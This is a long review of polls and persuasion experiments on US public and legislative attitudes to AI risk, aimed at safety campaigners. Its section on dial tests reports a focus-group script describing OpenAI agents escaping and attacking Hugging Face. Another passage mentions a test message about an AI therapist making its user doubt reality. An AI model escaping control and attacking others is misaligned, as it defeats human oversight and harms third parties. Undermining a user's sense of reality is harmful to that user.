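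Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit that survey researchers call *acquiescence*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that people should not cross, while 66% agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. A person can sincerely believe both, but campaigns for and against AI could each cite only the figure that supports their case.

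The format does not explain the whole gap between 82% and 21%. A ban on everything more powerful than today's systems covers much more than AI smarter than humans, and some voters may want a rule that covers only the latter. To find out, a pollster would have to ask voters to choose between that narrower rule and mandatory standards.

Sponsors can also raise support by putting two claims in one question. AIPI asked voters whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious *and* that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 84% agreed. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor it can't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing.

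The technology industry uses the same technique. TechNet (2025), an industry group, reports that 68% of voters think state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to spot security weaknesses in AI and should not set security standards for it. When AIPI asked who should regulate AI, 50% of voters would let states act until Congress does, another 20% would let them act indefinitely, and 16% would stop them altogether. TechNet and AIPI each found roughly 70% of voters on its side of the argument over state laws, so a legislator who receives both memos can learn little from them beyond who paid for each.

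The broad appetite for regulation survives these problems, because it turns up under many wordings and sponsors:

- AIPI's support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The lowest figure was for national-security testing.
- In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.
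- Some 80% of Americans favored a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, according to Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, the program selected policies for its series because earlier surveys had shown support for them in both parties.

Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. Fox News found them split among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In AIPI's survey, 55% of respondents supported international coordination on standards, which a worldwide pause would need, and 26% opposed it.

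### Extinction and loss of control

The October ABC poll is the most useful one on extinction because it asked about several risks in the same way.

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Share of Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
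| Humans become extinct | 33% |

A third of American adults is more than 80 million people, a surprisingly large number for a danger that, by Alfour's account, most lawmakers have never heard of. More than twice as many expect hacking.

An older, higher figure still circulates from May 2023, when 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The lower figure since then doesn't show that belief has halved, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster could truthfully say that AI *could* threaten civilization and also deny that the risk is high.

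Loss of control worries more people than extinction does. Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could want this without expecting AI to escape control, so the result doesn't show how many are worried.

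Concern about jobs is the most personal. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in June feared AI could put someone in their household out of work, with little difference by age, gender or education. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This gives some support to Sherman's plan to recruit people through everyday worries, but a correlation can't show that people who join because of jobs will stay involved because of extinction risk.

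Democrats and Republicans agree more about rules for AI than about its danger. In AIPI's survey they were 5 points apart on the off switch and on mandatory standards, but in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a September Economist/YouGov poll, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Campaigners who fear that AI will become a partisan issue have reason to watch the questions about danger, where the parties already differ. Either party could still take up the cause, since 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on AI and the rest were split almost evenly.

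These polls were also taken just after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, while company leaders were calling for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of those calls. Public concern could fall as news coverage declines.

There is much less evidence on how the British public views these risks. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) began a large tracking survey of the public, students and employers in April, but it is about employment. ControlAI should be careful about telling British lawmakers that their voters feel the same way as Americans.

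### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is where the numbers differ most. The four questions below all ask, in some sense, whether AI is a political priority.

| What the pollster asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Should 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection? | 81% "essential" or "important" |
| How important is each of these 16 issues to your vote this year? | 44% "very important" |
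| Which of these goals should be high priorities for the next Congress? | about 40% for new AI laws |
| What is the most important problem facing this country today? | 1% or less |

The first result comes from a question in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that mentioned AI, linked it to jobs, and asked whether a candidate should have a plan. Few people would say a candidate shouldn't have a plan, whatever the issue.

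In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI came 11th of 16 issues, with 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters calling it very important. The economy came first, at 84%. Respondents could call as many issues as they liked very important, and Pew's figures add up to an average of about eight per voter.

The third is from an AP-NORC poll of registered voters. According to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, AI laws drew about as much support as investigating the Trump administration, and half as much as lowering the cost of living.

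Gallup's interviewers offer no list in the last question, so people have to think of AI themselves. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July, and they gave about 1.3 answers each. The results had no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology," drew less than 0.5%, and its highest share since January was 1%. Even if every answer filed under "other" non-economic problems had been about AI, that would have added only 4%.

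Respondents also rarely name some very powerful issues, so this result doesn't prove that nobody cares about AI. In July, 1% of Gallup's respondents named abortion and less than half a percent named guns. In Pew's list, those two issues scored 46% and 45%, just ahead of AI at 44%. AI already resembles abortion and gun policy on both measures, but those issues have had organized issue publics for decades. A survey can't show whether AI's 44% includes such a group, though November's exit polls may give some idea.

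AI's salience seems to be rising from a low level. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues early in the year but found that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. An advocacy group's memo also cites a rise from 7% to 21% in the share of people who name AI as a priority in Navigator Research polls, though the memo deserves less weight than a pollster's own release. If those polls used the same format as Navigator Research (2025) did in March 2025, respondents chose priorities for Congress from a list, so the 21% had not necessarily thought of AI unprompted.

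Data centers may influence votes more than AI itself does. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, including 43% who dislike such leaders a lot, while only 8% like such leaders. A data center has a known location and a named politician who approved it, and Arnold thought this kind of traceable link between a decision and its effects would rouse inattentive citizens. But voters who are angry about noise and electricity bills would not necessarily be interested in a law on superintelligence, or satisfied by one.

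### What officials think

Surveys of officials are scarcer, and some ask about voters' views instead of the officials' own. In April 2026 the news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). 6% put AI and data centers in their top three, while 93% included inflation. Staff in the two parties gave almost the same answers. Their estimate is closer to the results of Gallup's open question than to those from Pew's list, so on this evidence the staff were not obviously wrong.

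An earlier edition of *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, from spring 2024 or before, gives more direct evidence of officials' own opinions. Most staff reported that the member of Congress they worked for thought it important to prioritize legislation on AI risks. Yet only 13% of staff thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 82% for a routine aviation bill. Members of Congress, like their voters, apparently say AI is important when asked but then focus on other issues, so a campaign should not treat such a statement in a briefing as a commitment to act.

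Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 US local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, including among Republican officials. Most of the AI systems that now worry people did not exist at the time, and local officials do not vote on national AI law.

In the most recent survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers about AI's uses and dangers, including loss of control (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, stresses their strong agreement on using AI for intelligence work and their fears about connecting it to nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the survey, and its AI and national security lead welcomed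 the results as a "wake up call." The views of 111 security specialists are a poor guide to what an ordinary legislator believes.

None of these surveys included the same question about extinction or loss of control for both officials and the public, so they can't be used to tell which group is more worried. This matters for choosing between audiences because the value of publicity depends on the gap between legislators' concern and that of their voters. ControlAI's briefing record doesn't help either, since it leaves out what lawmakers thought beforehand. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking a sample of legislators about the ABC list of risks.

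### Which public is already concerned

Most people in the US are already concerned about hacking, jobs and the speed of AI development. Most are probably concerned about loss of control as well, although the largest figures there come from questions that are easy to agree with. Only about a third see a high risk of extinction. A campaign about extinction could try to mobilize that third now, but it would still have to persuade the other two thirds.

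## Experiments on persuading the public and prompting it to act

Polls record what people think but don't test what would change their minds, so they can't show a campaign how to win over the two thirds of Americans who do not see a high risk of extinction from AI. Some researchers have tested this by showing people an argument, a talk or a story and measuring what changed. Most measured only opinions, usually within a few hours.

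### Arguments about extinction

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

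One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it came third from last at raising their estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments. The argument that experts take the danger seriously was the least effective. One reader of the post guessed that it backfired because it gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate, and people who had started higher moved down toward that number. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy," and with about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated.

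A public event gives people much longer to consider the case. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

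The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him.

Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but the results fit Alfour's view that the main problem is how few people have heard the argument. They also suggest that a second talk to the same audience would achieve less than the first.

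Reading about catastrophe may make people more negative about AI in general without convincing them of a particular danger. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterward, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive, and views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about control and testing differed before and after.

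In their main experiment, which tested wording, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI systems in either human terms, such as "smart engines," or mechanical ones. The choice of terms made little or no difference to the readers' views, so campaigners can probably worry less about writing that a model "thinks."

### Jobs, children or extinction

Sherman's plan to recruit people through everyday worries has some support from message testing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

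To find topics that would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

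This method only ranks the messages against each other, so the top message might prompt nobody to act, and even the bottom one might prompt a few people to devote their lives to the cause. The study didn't include a comparison group that saw no message, or give anyone a real petition to sign. Each theme also had only three messages, which is a small sample. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average would have been neutral.

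The 1980s movement against nuclear weapons mobilized large numbers of people against a mortal danger, which is an obvious objection to the psychological argument. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions remembered the bombing of their own cities.

If they are right, making AI risk feel personal should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on two other subjects, cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Participants wrote a story about how the problem would affect their own lives, with an AI system suggesting details. In the science version, for example, they imagined having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist. Other participants read an ordinary story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated,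 such as meeting a celebrity.

The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attacks (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against an ordinary story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
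| Support for policy, against an ordinary story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story clearly changed what people wanted the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarizing. They also asked different policy questions in the second study, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies the effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, as they were at Harvard. AI risk is probably more like satellite security for now, since few people have studied it. It will become more like science funding if the parties take opposite sides.

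A real incident can also make a danger less abstract. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran *dial tests* with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from the AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering.

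Engagious published no sample sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. As in the AI Impacts poll, telling people that important experts are worried was a weak argument.

The script opened with jobs, data centers and harm to children before it reached catastrophe. Some critics of AI safety campaigns worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people (the figure comes from a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). Stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about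 present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether such stories divert funding or regulators' attention. Still, a campaign can apparently talk to voters about both kinds of harm without one distracting from the other.

### Fading and competing messages

Research on political campaigns is a reason to expect little from any of these messages. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. The paper also reported nine new experiments, which provided ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as earlier research had, and their average effect was also zero.

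A summary by PoliSciData lists two exceptions. Persuasion worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. It also seemed to work when campaigners contacted voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect tended to fade.

Experiments can help a campaign find persuadable voters. The canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters its conversations persuaded, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have, according to Kalla and Broockman. A campaign about AI risk could copy this method by testing a message on a few thousand people before paying to show it to millions.

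By October, voters in a presidential election usually identify with a party and have heard both sides for months, whereas most people have heard little about superintelligence. Campaigning on AI risk is therefore more like contacting voters early in an election campaign, when persuasion is possible but may not last.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured how long persuasion about AI lasts. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing. A pessimistic version warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. An optimistic version promised growth and new jobs. A balanced version included both the hopes and the fears, and promised to promote the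 technology while protecting workers.

In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later found no difference between the groups. A sample of that size could have missed a lingering effect of a point or two. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. Even so, a campaign cannot assume that the people it persuades will still agree a few months later.

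Persuasion costs more when its effect fades. In the earlier illustrative example, an advertising campaign paid £2 for each person it persuaded. If the effect lasts two months, keeping that person persuaded for a year costs £12, even if the sixth advertisement works as well as the first.

The effects of messages may also fade faster outside a survey. People in this experiment had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. The effects were about twice as large among those who made few mistakes as in the full sample. Someone scrolling past an advertisement will usually pay less attention than either group.

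Opponents will also be sending messages. In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument for AI risk came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it, and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. A reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel its effect, but nobody has tested that on these arguments.

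The balanced statement in the three-country experiment was a larger test with a less discouraging result. When the hopeful side was added, demand for intervention still rose, by 4.0 points instead of 6.7. The comparison is imperfect because one imaginary politician presented both sides and still promised to protect workers, whereas a real opponent would say that no protection is needed.

Engagious also played its focus groups an optimistic script about AI, called the opposition script. People did not believe its claims about longer lives and abundant food, and they did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. AI companies with large advertising budgets would presumably write more persuasive messages.

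### Changing opinions without changing behavior

Battiston and colleagues also offered their respondents a choice of three petitions on Change.org, written to match the three statements. Respondents first said whether they would sign one, and at the end of the survey they could click through to the site to sign.

In the control group, 45% said they would sign something. Reading the pessimistic statement did not clearly change that. The estimated effect is a rise of 0.8 points, but it could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Only the statements that included good news therefore support the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. The pessimistic message, which most resembles what AI safety campaigners say, changed opinions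 without making people noticeably more or less willing to act.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign the petition, but only around 3% did. The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they can't say whether any statement increased the number of actual signatures. They calculate that 3% of the population would be 6.8 million signatures in the US. That estimate is optimistic, since everyone in the survey had just spent time thinking about AI and had the link in front of them.

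The balanced petition also did better in actual signatures than in stated intentions. In the control group, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition and 16% the balanced one. Among people who went on to sign, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Signing was public, and in a later survey people associated the balanced petition with the least anger and fear. A campaign that wants signatures may do better with a moderate text, though a moderate petition is far from a ban on superintelligence.

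### A story about getting results

Many people who care about an issue do nothing because they think acting would make no difference. *Political efficacy* is the belief that government responds when citizens make demands. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) tried to strengthen this belief among Americans who accept that people are causing climate change. Only 18% of them even somewhat agreed that the US government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change.

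All 5,879 participants watched a video about the climate. For two thirds of them, it included the news that Congress had recently passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history. Half of that group then watched a five-minute cartoon about a young woman who gives up on politics after her dog dies in a heatwave. An old man persuades her to help organize a march, thousands of people come, she speaks on national television, and a climate law passes.

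Learning about the real law barely increased people's belief that government listens, and did not lead them to take more action. If anything, it slightly reduced their support for further government action. The cartoon increased political efficacy by a further 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a short film that the researchers wrote and had produced for about $11,000.

It also affected some actions:

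- **Donations to climate lobbying groups** rose by 19%, from an average of $14.94 to about $17.80 out of a possible $80.
- **Clicks on a map of upcoming climate marches** rose from about 8% of people to 12%.
- **Emails to Congress** did not change. About 15% of the control group clicked through to the page for sending one, and the cartoon did not detectably raise or lower that.
- **Downloads of a guide to contacting legislators**, which the researchers offered in a later survey, did not clearly change either.

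That later survey took place one to four days after the cartoon, under another researcher's name, so that participants would not connect the two. Donations were still 16% higher among those who had seen the cartoon. This makes it unlikely that people were only trying to please the researchers, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasted through the following month.

The cartoon's failure to prompt emails matters more for AI campaigns than its success with donations, because the earlier case for mobilization depended on getting concerned voters to write to their legislators. Annie organizes a march in the cartoon, and viewers became more interested in marches, so a campaign that wants letters might need a story about someone who writes to a legislator.

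A story about AI might not work as well. Climate campaigners could point to a famous law that had just passed, and most of the participants were already very worried about climate change. The researchers credit the cartoon's effect mainly to political efficacy and to feelings of motivation and hope, but their evidence for this is only suggestive. Messages about extinction often leave people feeling helpless, so campaigners who use them might need to add an example of citizens who got what they asked for.

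### From sympathizer to activist

An organization needs people who stay involved after their first click. Page and colleagues cite 2021 surveys showing that many supporters don't act, even on a well-known issue. About two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and 28% of registered voters said they would be willing to contact officials about it, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year.

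Part of the problem is that people often see their worry as a private matter. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore get someone's attention but lead her to take a course instead of contacting her representative. An organizer has to persuade her that the government could do something about the threat, and then that it might listen to her.

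Telling a potential supporter how many others are already involved may not help. Page and colleagues cite a growing body of economic research which finds that people tend to do less for a political cause when they learn that more strangers are taking part, because they can leave the work to those strangers. If a group announces that its supporters have sent 10,000 letters, the next supporter may feel that hers is unnecessary. The cartoon may have lost some of its effect in this way, since it made viewers expect more people to contact Congress.

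People who already go to protests could be easier to recruit. From surveys in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, which they estimate at 20.2 million people. They use AI eagerly, are acutely worried about its risks, and go to protests much more often than the average citizen. A movement that presents itself as hostile to technology could put them off.

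Older people may be another receptive audience. In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points among those over 65. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers looked at many subgroups. But people aged 65 and over also responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children in the 18-message test, even though few of them are likely to be worried about losing their own jobs.

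None of these experiments tracked whether participants joined an organization and stayed, so they can show only what prompts an immediate action such as clicking a link. PauseAI UK wants long-term volunteers, who probably stay because of the friends they make and the responsibilities they take on, which a five-minute video can't provide.

### Does mobilization beat persuasion?

Two of these experiments measured both opinions and actions, so they are the best available test.

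| Message | Effect on opinion | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic statement about AI and jobs | 6.7 points more people want politicians to intervene | No clear change in willingness to sign a petition |
| Facts about a new climate law | Slightly less desire for further government action | None |
| The same facts and a story about a successful march | More desire for further government action | More donations and clicks on a map of marches, but no clear change in emails to Congress |

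Persuasion clearly doesn't turn into action by itself, which supports the first half of the case for mobilization.

Neither experiment tested the other half of the claim, that mobilization is cheaper. The two experiments were about different issues and used different kinds of message. The researchers also paid people to sit through the messages, whereas an advertiser with 2p to spend per person can't buy five minutes of anyone's attention. A fair test would show similar groups of people an argument about AI risk, a story about successful campaigning, both, or neither, and then count the letters each group sent over the next few months.

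The actions also required very little time or money. Clicking on a map takes a second, and most of those who click will never attend a march. The donations were real, but only one participant in nearly 6,000 would win the $80, so giving all of it away cost each person little more than a cent on average. Signing a petition took only a minute and a public signature, but that was enough to reduce the share from 43% to 3%. Going from signing to visiting a legislator's office is a bigger step still. If Kollman is right, the actions that demand the most should also impress legislators most, although how legislators respond to letters and calls is a separate question.

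The message that motivates people best may also fail to build support for the policies that a campaign about catastrophic risk seeks. Jobs ranked first in the 18-message test, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether messages about jobs build support for rules on dangerous AI systems. They argue that anger about jobs will make AI a bigger political issue, and that governments will then take up measures against the larger risks too.

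The three-country experiment gives limited support to that. The pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want some kind of intervention. But when people chose specific policies, all three statements raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies by similar small amounts. The pessimists differed clearly from the optimists on a robot tax. A legislator could satisfy voters worried about their jobs with that tax and do nothing about superintelligence, which is the kind of substitution Leicht warned about.

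In the dial tests, however, participants backed six modest policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, including federal testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory reports of incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off AI in a crisis. Conservatives, who distrust bureaucracy, liked these specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation." A campaign for rules like these may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction. Engagious did not list a ban on superintelligence among the policies it tested, and voters worried only about jobs or data centers would have a much less obvious reason to ask for one.

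## Field experiments on legislators

A campaign can count how many legislators signed something, but the count doesn't show how many would have signed anyway. A *field experiment* can separate the two. Researchers join a group that is lobbying for something real and randomly choose which legislators it approaches or what it tells them. If those legislators then behave differently from the rest, either the lobbying worked or the difference arose by chance, and the researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

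Most of these experiments took place in US state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members, compared with 535 in Congress. Some tested the effects of information from advocates, and others tested the effects of polls of legislators' own districts or calls from constituents.

### Emails about AI policy

One of the experiments was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about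 economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

The researchers then counted link clicks, sign-ups for a webinar for legislators, and attendance at the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to show that either works better. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical version did as well as the competitive one in both parties.

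These percentages are relative. If 3 in 100 offices had engaged with the control email (an illustrative figure), a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 engaged with a story. Some of the increase may have come from the links themselves, since a news story is more tempting to click on than an organization's home page. The person clicking may have been an assistant. The study measured attention, which is part of reach, but not legislators' beliefs or votes.

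The study is more useful for identifying which offices pay attention. Engagement was higher among offices in well-staffed, year-round legislatures and among those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. A campaign that relies on email will therefore tend to miss part-time legislators with few staff, who probably have the fewest other sources of information.

### Briefings by an insider

The best evidence that briefings work comes from a field experiment in a Southern state legislature, described in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018). Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills and arranged to brief 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random and explained what problem each one addressed,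 what it would change and what it would cost. The 12 bills he left out for that member served as the comparison.

All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he briefed 74 of them in person. Legislators later cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. (A cosponsor publicly adds her name to a colleague's bill.) The difference is 5.4 percentage points, and the true effect probably lies between 1 and 10 points.

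Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that, in practice, this result means talking to 20 legislators about a bill wins it one more cosponsor. The earlier illustrative budget now looks optimistic, because it assumed that one briefing in ten leads to an amendment, which takes far more work than cosponsoring a bill.

The experiment also shows that a raw conversion rate can overstate the effect of briefings, since about 60% of the signatures that followed a briefing would have appeared without it. Nobody can calculate that share for ControlAI's briefings, because they were not randomized. It might be small, since few lawmakers would back a statement on superintelligence unprompted. But some might have signed after a short email, which costs much less than a briefing.

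Legislators seem to have listened to what Zelizer told them. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor later fixed. Members who heard about the bill from Zelizer while it was still flawed were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, so the finding could be due to chance. Campaigns with badly drafted proposals still have reason for caution, because a careful briefing may lose them support.

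He also checked whether the briefings had merely made people aware that the bills existed. If so, the briefings should have had less effect for bills that reached the floor, since everyone hears about those. The effect was about the same, at 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest.

The briefings mainly influenced legislators who often cosponsored the bill sponsor's other bills, and made little difference to those who seldom did. In the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer concludes that information can increase polarization because it leads natural supporters to back a bill but doesn't persuade natural opponents. The pattern was clearest when he measured cosponsorship in the same session as the briefings, and weaker when he used the previous session. If the pattern holds for AI, the first briefings should go to legislators who already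 tend to support the sponsor's bills.

### Do briefed legislators persuade their colleagues?

Under the earlier model, a briefing is worth more if the legislator goes on to convince others. Zelizer tested this in the same legislature in 2016. Members there shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together in a common room, where he had a desk and could hear how much they told each other. He combined the two years' data and estimated that briefing a member had about 60% as much effect on whether the officemate signed as on whether the member did.

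By contrast, a study by Rogowski and Sinclair, cited by Zelizer, used the lottery for office space in Congress and found no consequential influence between members with neighboring offices. Members of Congress work in separate suites, so they have fewer chances to overhear each other.

A colleague's expertise may influence legislators more than proximity does. On the same podcast, Christian Fong described what happens when a member of Congress joins a committee partway through a session, usually because another member has died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, which left little room for an increase. Members weren't randomly assigned to committees, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it gives a campaign a reason to start with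 committee members whose bills attract many cosponsors, since others may be taking their advice.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

An intern for a respected caucus is not a typical advocate. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with advocates who openly wanted something from legislators. The first was in the Southern legislature, and the other three were in a well-staffed Northeastern one.

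| Who lobbied, and how | Legislators in the study | What the researchers counted | Effect in percentage points (likely range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veterans' advocate, in person, on 16 veterans bills | 81 | Cosponsorships | −1.2 (−5 to 3) |
| A college's lobbyist, by email, on two budget items | 210 | Supportive tweets | −1.4 (−4 to 1) |
| The same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | 206 | Supportive tweets | −0.9 (−4 to 2) |
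| The head of a college trade association, by email | 196 | Supportive tweets | 0 (nobody tweeted) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The veterans' advocate is the most instructive case because he already had ties to the legislature. He was a disabled veteran who had interned there and interviewed its members on his own television show, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him.

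In the same experiment, a staffer for the Veterans Caucus gave other legislators the same information. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But by chance, he covered two popular bills more often than expected. After correcting for that, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at 4 percentage points, with a likely range from −2 to 10.

The paper concludes that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust it from nonpartisan staff. The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, which may well be right, because the gap of about 5 points between the two messengers could easily be chance. The advocate may also have won one extra signature for every 33 bills he discussed, which would be a modest success.

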